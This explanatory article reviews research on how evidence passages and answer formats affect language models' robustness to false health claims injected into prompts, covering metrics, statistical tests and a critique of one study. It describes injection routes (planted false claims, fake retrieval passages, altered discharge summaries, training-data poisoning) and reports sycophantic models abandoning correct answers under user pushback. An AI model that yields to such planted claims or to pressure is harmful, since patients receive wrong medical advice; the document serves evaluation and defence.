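# How Task Structure Affects Large Language Model Robustness to Injected Misinformation

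## Injected misinformation, evidence passages and answer options

A large language model learns patterns from a large body of text and then writes a continuation of whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now ask them about their health. *Injected misinformation* is a false statement that someone adds to a prompt without changing the question or its correct answer. It can make a model answer wrongly when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Some researchers suspect that the damage depends partly on how the task is structured, such as whether it supplies a passage of relevant evidence with the question or makes the model choose its answer from a fixed list.

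### Stored knowledge and the prompt

A model can draw an answer from its training or from its prompt. What it learned in training is its *stored knowledge*, which papers usually call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will most likely continue with "Budapest", although the prompt doesn't contain the name. A model can also use a fact as soon as it appears in the prompt, even if that fact appeared nowhere in its training.

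*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests whether a model follows its stored knowledge or the prompt when the two conflict. It uses a short prompt from earlier work by Yu and colleagues: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" A model that continues with "Warsaw" has relied on its stored knowledge, and one that continues with "London" has relied on the prompt. Since a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, one can also compare P(Warsaw | prompt) with P(London | prompt) directly.

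A good model should not ignore every prompt that contradicts its training, because facts can change after training ends. Argentina were football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model trained before that match would still have Argentina as champions. A user who puts the new result at the top of the prompt wants the model to use it. As text, this update looks the same as injected misinformation, because in both cases a sentence in the prompt contradicts something the model learned earlier.

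Whether a model should rely on the prompt or on its stored knowledge depends on the task, and *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) sorts tasks on that basis. Copying a sentence out of a passage takes hardly any knowledge of the subject. If a question asks what a passage implies, the model should answer from the passage, even where its stored knowledge disagrees. It should answer a general question from stored knowledge, even if the prompt includes a distracting passage. In other tasks, it should give both answers and explain the disagreement. A false statement in the prompt causes a different problem in each of these tasks, which is one reason to expect task structure to affect robustness.

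### How false statements reach a prompt

The most ordinary source of misinformation in a prompt is the user's own mistaken belief. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 patient questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with verified clinicians, in which the clinician corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In one, a person with a small bump under an armpit asks about the best treatments for lymphoma, though nobody has diagnosed it. Having the falsehood built into the question makes the material realistic but rather awkward for an experiment, because there is no clean version of the same question to compare it with.

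An experimenter can get round this by writing the false belief as a sentence of its own. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, put a false health claim in front of an otherwise unchanged prompt:

$$p_{\mathrm{MF}} = s_{\mathrm{mis}} \oplus p_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the original prompt, $s_{\mathrm{mis}}$ is the false claim, and $\oplus$ joins the two. The subscript MF stands for "misinformation framing", the paper's name for the procedure. Only the first sentence differs, so any change in the answer comes from that sentence.

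False statements also arrive in documents. Many question-answering systems first search a collection of texts, or the web, and paste the best matches into the prompt, along with any errors they contain. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* by adding fake passages to a collection of a million real Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote some of the fakes and a text generator produced others, and all of them had to look realistic while contradicting the original. One fake moved Super Bowl 50 from California in February 2016 to Denver in December 2015. Pan and colleagues count both honest mistakes and deliberate disinformation as misinformation, which seems right here, since a model receives the same words either way.

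Something similar happens outside the laboratory. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

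In hospitals, the document may be a patient's record. A clinician who pastes an old discharge summary into a prompt also passes on any errors in it. The study behind Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* simulated this by adding one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. In one, the added advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus was to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". The fabricated sentence matches the tone of the surrounding text and is part of the document the model is supposed to work from.

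Finally, someone may plant a falsehood on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks through the prompt into direct ones, in which the attacker is the user, and indirect ones, in which the attacker alters a web page or document that the system will later read. Its broader term, prompt injection, mostly covers planted instructions that override what the developer told the model to do. Injected misinformation can arrive in the same ways, but it adds a false claim rather than an instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none in the advice about milk.

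The question here concerns only misinformation that enters through the prompt. NIST treats data poisoning, which puts false data into training, as a separate class of attack. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack by replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors. The misinformation is then in the model's stored knowledge, so it can't be removed from the prompt to get a clean answer from the same model for comparison.

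### One question in four versions

Some tasks supply an *evidence passage*, a text that comes with the question and on which the model should base its answer. Supplying one is called *grounding*. Tasks also differ in answer format. In a *closed format* the model must choose its answer from a fixed list, such as yes/no, four lettered options or three labels, while in an *open format* it answers in its own words.

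Papers such as *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) call a question "open-book" if it comes with a passage and "closed-book" if it doesn't, as in school exams. These terms are easy to confuse with the ones for answer format, which is a separate property. For example, a yes/no question about an abstract is both open-book and closed-format.

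This invented example varies the evidence passage and the answer options separately. The question is whether antibiotics shorten a common cold, and the correct answer is no. The evidence passage, also invented, describes a small trial. All four prompts contain the same false sentence, shown in italics.

| | Closed format | Open format |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence passage | *Antibiotics kill the cold virus and cut a cold from a week to three days.* Do antibiotics shorten a common cold? Answer yes, no or maybe. | *Antibiotics kill the cold virus and cut a cold from a week to three days.* Do antibiotics shorten a common cold? Answer in your own words. |
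| Evidence passage | *Antibiotics kill the cold virus and cut a cold from a week to three days.* In a trial, 200 adults with a cold took an antibiotic and 200 took a placebo. Symptoms lasted 7.1 days on average with the antibiotic and 7.0 days with the placebo. Do antibiotics shorten a common cold? Answer yes, no or maybe. | *Antibiotics kill the cold virus and cut a cold from a week to three days.* In a trial, 200 adults with a cold took an antibiotic and 200 took a placebo. Symptoms lasted 7.1 days on average with the antibiotic and 7.0 days with the placebo. Do antibiotics shorten a common cold? Answer in your own words. |

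In the top row, the false sentence is the only medical claim in the prompt, so it conflicts only with the model's stored knowledge. In the bottom row, it also conflicts with the passage in the prompt. The standard names, which Fouilhé and colleagues take from a taxonomy by Xu and colleagues, are *context-memory conflict* for a conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge, and *inter-context conflict* for one between parts of the prompt. With the passage present, a model could answer "no" by comparing 7.1 with 7.0, even if it had learned nothing about colds.

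That holds only while the passage is true. Suppose someone changes 7.1 to 3.1 in the trial report and drops the sentence in italics. The evidence passage is now the misinformation, and a model that follows it faithfully will get the answer wrong. Pan and colleagues' fake Wikipedia passages and the altered discharge summaries are of this kind. A user's mistaken belief is usually separate from the evidence passage, if there is one.

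The columns differ in how a model can respond to the false sentence. If it must choose one of three words, it can reject the claim ("no"), accept it ("yes") or remain undecided ("maybe"), and both "yes" and "maybe" count as errors. If it answered in its own words, it could correct the claim outright. It could also answer correctly but suggest a few lines later asking a doctor for antibiotics just in case, and someone would have to decide whether to count that answer as right.

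The false sentence in the table is a *targeted claim*, meaning that it supports one particular wrong answer, here "yes". "Hot baths prevent colds" would also be a false sentence about colds, but it would not support any of the three answers. Experiments differ a good deal in whether they use targeted claims, which is easy to overlook when comparing them.

### PubMedQA, MedQA and vaccine stance

Much of the research reuses a few public datasets. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is the main one with an evidence passage. Its items come from biomedical articles that have a question as their title and answer it at the end of the abstract. The title is the question, and the abstract without its conclusion is the passage. Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 items yes, no or maybe. The question in one item is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces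 atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after the surgery. The passage contains the rates, 16% of patients with statins and 33% without, and the correct answer is yes.

Because the passage omits the article's conclusion, it seldom states the answer directly, and a model has to work it out from the evidence. In a sample of 200 items, 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. The correct answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the labelled items, "no" for 33.8% and "maybe" for 11.0%. Each answer reflects the conclusion of a single article, based on that article's own data, and may differ from the settled medical view.

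In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA, a dataset of questions from medical licensing exams. It includes 12,723 questions in English from the United States. They removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four. A typical question describes a patient at length. In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days and had unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

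These details describe the patient, but they aren't an evidence passage because they don't include the medical knowledge that connects the findings to chlamydia. In the original task, systems searched 18 textbooks for that knowledge. Zhao and Yang use MedQA as a plain four-option test, so the model has to rely on stored knowledge.

The third dataset consists of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. For *Winds of Change*, Poddar, Mondal and colleagues (2021) had three crowdworkers label each of 1,700 tweets as Pro-Vax, Anti-Vax or Neutral, and combined the results with an earlier collection. Zhao and Yang call the same labels favor, against and neutral. All three crowdworkers chose the same label for 785 tweets, and two of the three agreed on 821. Poddar and colleagues discarded the other 94, on which all three differed. They noted that the stance of many of the tweets with a two-to-one split was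 open to interpretation, so the correct label is less clear-cut here than the correct answer on a licensing exam.

A stance item includes a tweet to classify but no separate evidence. The correct label depends on what the tweet's author thinks of vaccines, not on whether they work, so a false claim about vaccines in the prompt is irrelevant to the label, even if it is on the same topic.

All three datasets are closed format. In the table above, PubMedQA belongs in the lower left cell, MedQA and vaccine stance belong in the upper left, and the open column is empty. The reason for using closed formats is mostly practical, since a program can check a letter or a label against a key, while a person or a second model must judge a free answer. Sun and colleagues turned most of their own tasks into multiple-choice questions after finding that grading by a model went wrong when stored knowledge and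 context disagreed. Without an open-format dataset, comparing these three cannot show the effect of a fixed list of answers, which is a difficulty for Zhao and Yang's suggestion that task structure shapes vulnerability.

Researchers have changed either the evidence passage or the answer format in PubMedQA while keeping the other the same, though for other purposes. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, uses a variant that removes the abstract and keeps the yes/no/maybe list, although the system then has to find evidence elsewhere. In *RAmbla*, Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2024) kept the abstracts but asked for a one-word answer in one task and a free answer in a second. In another task, they rewrote the abstracts to reverse their meaning. An experiment on injected misinformation also needs to change one feature at a time, and to use the same false statement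 in every version.

The question is whether, and under what conditions, an evidence passage or a fixed list of answers reduces the damage from a false statement when the rest of the task stays the same. The effect may well depend on whether the passage is true or contains the falsehood, and on whether the falsehood is a loosely related claim or one that names an option on the list.

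## How the damage is measured

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, once from a clean prompt and once with a targeted false claim in the prompt. It gets 70 right the first time and 55 right the second time. In this invented experiment some answers improved while others got worse:

| Clean answer | Answer after injection | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 50 |
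| Correct | The wrong option that the claim supports | 16 |
| Correct | Another wrong option | 4 |
| Wrong | Correct | 5 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 5 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 20 |

In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ under the clean prompt, $a'_i$ is its answer after the injection, $g_i$ is the correct answer, and $t_i$ is the wrong option that the false claim supports. $N$ is the number of questions, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

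### Drops, flips and attack success

The *accuracy drop* is clean accuracy minus accuracy after the injection:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[a_i=g_i]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[a'_i=g_i]$$

That gives 70% − 55%, or 15 percentage points. Some papers also report the second term alone, as *accuracy under attack*, which is 55% here. A model that fell from 56% to 55% would have the same accuracy under attack, even though the false claims hardly affected it.

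The drop in accuracy is a net figure, here 20 lost answers minus 5 gained ones, so it can be close to zero even when many answers change. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that contained a false statement for every wrong option and a true one for the correct option. Mean accuracy across 11 model configurations fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%. However, the models lost 18.7% of the answers they had originally got right, and made up for most of that loss on questions they had got wrong before.

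The *flip rate* is the share of all answers that change:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[a_i\neq a'_i]$$

In the example, the flip rate is (20 + 5 + 5)/100, or 30%. This includes five answers that got better and five that were wrong both times. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had a user disagree with a model's answer to an arithmetic problem, then asked the model to answer again. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points, mostly after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Both models would have high flip rates, although only Haiku's behavior was a problem.

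Even together, the drop and the flip rate don't show how many correct answers a model lost. The drop is losses minus gains, and the flip rate is losses plus gains plus changes from one wrong answer to another, so there are two equations with three unknowns. In the example, a drop of 15 points and a flip rate of 30% fit any number of lost answers from 15 to 22. Zhao and Yang report that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped about 19.5% of their answers, while their accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points respectively. They conclude that GPT-4.1-Nano flipped more correct answers and that Qwen more often switched between wrong ones. They may be right, but the figures would also fit if Qwen had gained a few more correct answers.

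The *attack success rate* (ASR) measures the losses directly. It uses only the set $C$ of questions that the model answered correctly under the clean prompt. The *targeted attack success rate* (TASR) is the share of the same set that moved to the option the claim supports. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, define them as

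$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{1}[a'_i\neq g_i],\qquad \text{TASR}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{1}[a'_i=t_i]$$

In the example, ASR is 20/70 (28.6%) and TASR is 16/70 (22.9%). In the other four losses, the model chose options that the claim didn't support, so it may have been confused rather than persuaded. TASR can't be computed for a loosely related falsehood, because such a claim has no target $t_i$.

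Papers use different names for ASR. *Who Flips?* (2026), for example, reports that Qwen3.5-35B "flips" on 17.5% of its initially correct answers, which is an ASR as defined here. A weakness of ASR is that it covers only the questions a model initially answered correctly, and these differ from model to model. If a weak model gets only the easy questions right, its ASR describes only easy questions.

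*Uptake above the clean base rate* uses all the questions, including those that the model got wrong at the start:

$$\text{uptake}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[a'_i=t_i]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbf{1}[a_i=t_i]$$

Suppose the model chose the targeted option on 10 questions under the clean prompt and kept it after injection, and that all five changes from one wrong answer to another went to that option. The model then chooses the targeted option on 10 + 16 + 5 = 31 questions after injection, and uptake is 21 points above the base rate. Linzmayer and Elhadad use this measure to separate movement toward the false answer from a general loss of accuracy. It doesn't include the four correct answers that changed to other answers.

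### Testing a drop on paired answers

A model might lose 20 answers and gain 5 by luck. Because the same questions appear in both conditions, the data form pairs, and the usual test for paired yes/no outcomes is McNemar's. It sets aside the 75 questions that were correct both times or wrong both times. If the false claims had no effect on accuracy, each of the other 25 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5:

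$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{25}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{25}=2\times\frac{68{,}406}{33{,}554{,}432}\approx 0.004$$

If accuracy on 100 questions drops by 15 points, a test that treats the two conditions as separate groups of questions gives a p-value of about 0.03, however the individual answers changed. McNemar's test, which compares the two answers to each question, gives 0.00006 for 15 losses and no gains, but about 0.08 for 40 losses and 25 gains. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts on a set of scanned documents, describes an unpaired test on such data as "both invalid and less powerful".

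Pairing also narrows the confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) computes the standard error from the difference on each question instead of from the two averages. In the example, the interval for the drop is 5.6 to 24.4 points with pairing and 1.7 to 28.3 without it.

The exact test is somewhat conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its error rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect. At a nominal 5% level, its false alarm rate averaged only 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and whose error rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For a split of 20 against 5, the mid-p value is 0.0025, which leaves the conclusion unchanged. The choice of test matters more when few answers change. In one of their examples, seven patients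 changed in one direction and one in the other, and the p-value is 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with the mid-p test.

### Tasks with different numbers of answers

Guessing scores 50% on average when there are two options and 25% when there are four, so the same raw drop can mean different things. A common correction rescales accuracy $A$ on questions with $k$ options so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. *MuseBench* (2026) and *FactoryBench* (2026), which both mix questions with different chance levels, use versions of it:

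$$A^{*}=\frac{A-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

| Options | 70% rescaled | 55% rescaled | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Three quarters |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.325 | About two fifths |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | One third |

PubMedQA and the vaccine tweets have three labels and MedQA has four options, so this affects any comparison of raw drops between them.

The correction assumes that a guesser picks evenly among the options, which fits some datasets poorly. In PubMedQA, the correct answer is "yes" for 55% of items. A model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 55% would therefore do no better than one that always said "yes", but the formula would still give it a score of 0.325.

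Targeted claims cause another difficulty, because they can push a model's accuracy well below chance. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, scored 51.1% on a set of four-option questions. When the prompt asserted that a particular wrong option was correct, it scored 13.9%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

The number of options affects the other measures too. With two options, a wrong answer can't change into another wrong answer, which removes one source of flips. ASR and TASR become identical when the only wrong option is the target. With four options, a model that switches from the correct option to a random wrong one picks the target a third of the time.

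### Answers that change by themselves

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Some answers would therefore change between two runs of the same clean prompt. A model that always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and picks evenly among the options on the other 40 should get about 70 right on every run. Between two clean runs, about 30 of its answers would change, which gives the same 30% flip rate as in the main example without any misinformation. It would also lose 7 or 8 of its correct answers, an ASR of about 11%. The accuracy drop would be near zero, because random gains balance random losses.

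To measure the size of this effect, Linzmayer and Elhadad ran clean prompts repeatedly on the DeepSeek model. They took 444 questions that it had answered correctly on the first run and scored its answers from the remaining clean runs as if they came from an attack.

| Prompt | ASR | TASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt again | 20.5% | 5.2% |
| Fabricated medical evidence | 73.9% | 69.4% |
| Bare assertion of the wrong answer | 87.6% | 86.0% |

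The false statements clearly had an effect far beyond chance. But an ASR of 20% from this model on these questions would not have shown any effect, because random changes alone could have produced it, and readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only the ASR. TASR is much less sensitive to random changes, since they seldom produce the target answer.

Setting the temperature to 0, as Zhao and Yang did, makes a model choose the most likely word each time. This removes most of the randomness, but not always all. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini still produced different texts in roughly 24% of repeated runs, though different texts can contain the same answer.

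Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a two-option question a probability of 51%. At temperature 0 it always answers correctly, but a false claim that lowers the probability to 49% makes it always answer incorrectly. A claim that lowers the probability on another question from 95% to 55% has a much larger effect, but the answer stays the same, so the effect doesn't show up in any measure based on the answers. Miller recommends using the probabilities themselves where they are available, and otherwise averaging several answers per question. In an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. The rest comes from which questions are in the test, which *Measuring all the noises of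 LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise, as opposed to the prediction noise in the answers.

Borderline questions also make it harder to compare datasets. Huang and Zhang asked models for moral judgments and found that an opposing opinion shifted a model's answers about 40 points more on items where its own answers had been divided than on items where they had all agreed. Models could therefore look more vulnerable on a dataset with many borderline questions than on one with the same structure but fewer of them.

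Part of the drop in performance could come from the distraction of any extra text, not from the misinformation itself. Repeating the clean prompt doesn't measure this effect, so an experiment also needs a control that adds a harmless sentence, such as a true but irrelevant statement of the same length.

### Many prompts from few questions

An experimenter can also reach 100 items by writing ten false claims for each of ten questions. Results for the same question will then tend to be correlated, and McNemar's test, which assumes independent items, will overstate the evidence. In the worst case, all 20 losses come from two questions that the model got wrong under every claim, and all five gains come from a third question.

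Miller's solution is a clustered standard error. If $d_{ic}$ is the difference on item $i$ of question $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average difference, then

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

In that worst case, the standard error rises from 4.8 points to 14.2, and a 15-point drop is no longer distinguishable from zero. An increase of this size is realistic, since Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

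One can also resample whole questions, keeping each question's variants together. *IBBench-Light* (2026) does this with 12 basic tasks that have 12 variants each, so it treats its sample as 12 tasks, not 144.

### Judging open answers and harm

With open answers, someone has to decide both whether an answer is correct and whether it has changed. Researchers often give this job to a second language model, whose mistakes affect the result. Suppose this judge accepts 90% of correct answers but also 20% of wrong ones. If true accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, measured accuracy falls from 69% to 58.5%. The measured drop is 10.5 points instead of 15, so the open format would seem more robust than a closed one with the same true drop.

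This assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, which is doubtful. Sun and colleagues had trouble with model grading when the prompt contradicted stored knowledge, as injected misinformation does.

Experimenters can check a model judge against human annotators, but the check applies only to the question the judge was asked. Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 to decide whether a text mentioned the false statement, and on 100 texts it agreed almost perfectly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The annotator had no clinical training and the task didn't require any, so the agreement is little evidence about whether a model can recognize bad medical advice.

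The measures described so far treat harmless and dangerous errors the same. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers to review 89 model responses to prompts containing false claims. They scored each response on its final answer, its use of the false claim, its grounding in the facts of the case and its potential harm. A response counted as worst-case if it gave a wrong answer, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm.

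In the main count, which used the more cautious judgment where two people had reviewed a response, 38.2% of responses were worst cases. The figure drops to 20.2% if both reviewers had to call the response a worst case. The counting rule matters because pairs of reviewers gave the same harm score only 62.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for correctness. The 38.2% is also probably too high as an estimate for all answers, because the sample seems to contain more failures than usual. At least 84% of the sampled responses were wrong, while the three models that produced them got between 47% and 70% of all questions wrong under a single false claim.

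### Varying the passage and the format separately

Published studies differ too much for comparisons between them to settle the effect of task structure. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies, of which 17 used open questions and 10 used multiple choice. They did not pool the results because the models, datasets and test methods varied so much.

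A *factorial* experiment would avoid this by testing each question in every combination of conditions, with and without its evidence passage, in a closed and an open format, and with and without the false claim. That makes eight prompts per question. Such designs are practical. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five models on 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of instructions.

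Zhao and Yang matched false claims to questions with TF-IDF, a method that scores texts by the distinctive words they share. Different datasets therefore received different claims, and some claims may have been closer to their questions than others. A controlled comparison of task structures would need the same false claim in all four versions of a question.

The results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

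| | Closed format | Open format |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence passage | 70% → 55% (drop 15) | 60% → 35% (drop 25) |
| Evidence passage | 90% → 80% (drop 10) | 85% → 75% (drop 10) |

The passage reduces the drop by 5 points in the closed format and by 15 in the open format. The list of options reduces it by 10 points without a passage and not at all with one. The *interaction* is the difference between the passage's effects in the two formats, 15 − 5 = 10 points. If this interaction is real, closed formats would protect only on questions without evidence.

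McNemar's test compares only two conditions, so it can't establish an interaction. A significant drop without the passage and a nonsignificant drop with it don't show that the passage helps. For example, 20 losses against 5 gains gives p = 0.004 and 14 against 5 gives p = 0.06, but the two drops differ by only 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The experimenter should instead calculate the difference between the drops for each question and test its average. With several claims per question or several language models, the experimenter can test the interaction with a mixed-effects model, which is a regression that gives each question its own baseline. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents mixed-effects models as a generalization of Miller's clustered errors.

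The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. In the closed column, the passage reduces the drop in accuracy from 15 points to 10. But the false claim divides the model's odds (correct answers per wrong one) by 1.9 without the passage and by 2.25 with it, so on this scale the passage seems to make the damage slightly worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses the logarithm of the odds to compare two datasets whose accuracies are about 20 points apart, because a high score leaves less room for a gain. An evidence passage often raises clean accuracy by a similar amount, so a claim that it protects the model is much stronger if it holds on both scales.

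A closed format can introduce bias. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, an opposing opinion lowered the share of "yes" answers by about 7 percentage points, averaged over two opposite wordings of the question. If "no" were usually correct, this shift toward "no" would look like resistance to misinformation. Asking every question in both wordings largely removes the problem.

Such an experiment needs more questions than a simple test for a drop. If answers change about as often as in the main example, and independently in each condition, the experiment needs about 360 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two drops, and about 710 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction across all four cells. Zhao and Yang used 100 questions from each dataset.

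## The three-task comparison behind the claim

The suggestion that task structure protects models comes from Zhao and Yang's July 2026 paper. They tested four small language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1-Nano and a Llama model, on 100 items each from PubMedQA, MedQA and the vaccine tweets. Each model answered every item twice at temperature 0, once with the plain prompt and once with a false health claim placed before it.

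Zhao and Yang took the claims from three collections. In *COVIDLIES*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues compiled 86 misconceptions from a Wikipedia article about COVID-19 misinformation. In *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) gathered 1,855 claims from web searches for the HealthVer dataset. The third collection was the World Health Organization's lists of myths. For each item, Zhao and Yang used TF-IDF word overlap to pick a claim, and told the model in the prompt that the claim was unsupported.

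This is a mild form of injection, closer to a user who mentions a rumor than to one who believes it. Accuracy still fell by 7.2 points on average. In a separate test, Zhao and Yang rewrote prompts in everyday language, as a patient might describe symptoms, which lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

### Changes by task and model

The average hides large differences between the tasks (all figures are changes in percentage points):

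| | PubMedQA | MedQA | Vaccine stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Average of the other three models | −6.7 | −4.3 | −15.3 |
| Average of all four models | −5.8 | −3.5 | −12.3 |

Zhao and Yang attribute the pattern to task structure. PubMedQA gives the model an abstract to reason from, and MedQA gives it answer options to choose from. They suggest that these features "may partially reduce" the influence of a false claim, which would leave vaccine stance the most exposed of the three tasks. They are right to be cautious, because they did not run any task with and without its passage or its options.

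The explanation fits even these three tasks poorly. All three have a fixed list of answers, so the list can't explain why the losses on vaccine stance and MedQA differ. Only PubMedQA has an evidence passage. If the passage protected the model, it should have lost fewer points on PubMedQA than on MedQA, but it lost 2.3 more. The order stays the same after rescaling for guessing, with losses of 4.7 points on MedQA, 8.6 on PubMedQA and 18.4 on vaccine stance.

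Llama doesn't show the pattern. It lost 3 points on PubMedQA, where it had an abstract, and 3 points on vaccine stance, where it had none. The average loss on vaccine stance is large because of the other three models.

The models differed about as much as the tasks did. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama lost 2.3 points, Qwen 6 and GPT-4.1-Nano 8, which leaves about 12 for the fourth model. Because there were only four models, replacing one could change the task averages a good deal.

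### What 100 questions can show

Each task has 100 questions, so one question equals one percentage point. Under the exact McNemar test, a net loss of fewer than six questions can't be significant at the 5% level, whatever the mix of gains and losses. Five losses and no gains give p = 0.063, while six losses and no gains give p = 0.031. Llama's losses of 3, 1 and 3 questions are therefore all compatible with no effect. The average losses on MedQA and PubMedQA are also below six.

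Averaging over four models reduces the noise, but less than it would if each model had answered different questions. Suppose 15 in 100 of each model's answers changed between right and wrong, which is somewhat below the flip rates of Qwen and GPT-4.1-Nano. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two task averages would then be about 5 points if the models' changes were unrelated, and about 11 points if all four models changed on the same questions. The real margin is probably in between.

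The 2.3-point gap between PubMedQA and MedQA is well within either margin, so the data don't show whether a passage helps or hurts. Vaccine stance lost 8.8 points more than MedQA and 6.5 more than PubMedQA. Both gaps exceed the smaller margin but not the larger one, so the false claims probably did more damage on vaccine stance than on the other two tasks.

Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals for accuracy with and without misinformation do not overlap, but their table shows an overlap for three of the four models. If each interval covers a model's 300 answers, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a margin of 5 or 6 points. Two intervals then separate only when accuracy drops by more than 10 or 11 points, and only one model lost that much. The overlap doesn't rule out a real effect in the other models, because the intervals are unpaired. The paper is also inconsistent about its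 range of flip rates, which its abstract puts at 9% to 38%.

### COVID-19 claims in front of exam questions

The false claims also suited some tasks better than others, a problem that more data would not fix. The COVIDLIES misconceptions all concern COVID-19, as do the 80 questions from which Sarrouti and colleagues collected their claims. The WHO's "Mythbusters" also relate to COVID-19, according to GOLD's *MYTHBUSTERS FROM WHO* (2020), a notice on a website about chronic lung disease.

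The vaccine tweets are also about COVID-19. PubMedQA came out in 2019, so none of its items can be about the disease, and MedQA's questions cover all of medicine. A list of COVID-19 myths is unlikely to make lupus look like a better answer than chlamydia for the young man with painful urination in the earlier example.

Matching by word overlap could do little about this. Hossain and colleagues tested TF-IDF on tweets that agreed or disagreed with at least one of the misconceptions on their list. It ranked a relevant misconception first for 30.6% of these tweets and put one in the top five for 60.3%. These tweets were about COVID-19, and the list contains a good match for them. An exam question about the urinary tract may have no good match, and TF-IDF will still return whichever claim shares the most distinctive words with it.

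A more sophisticated measure also produced many loose matches. Hossain and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model, to choose 6,761 pairs of tweets and misconceptions for medical researchers to label. The researchers marked 85% of the pairs "No Stance", meaning that the tweet was neutral toward the misconception or had nothing to do with it. In one pair, the tweet warned that the virus spreads quickly in dense cities, and the misconception was that it can't live in warm climates.

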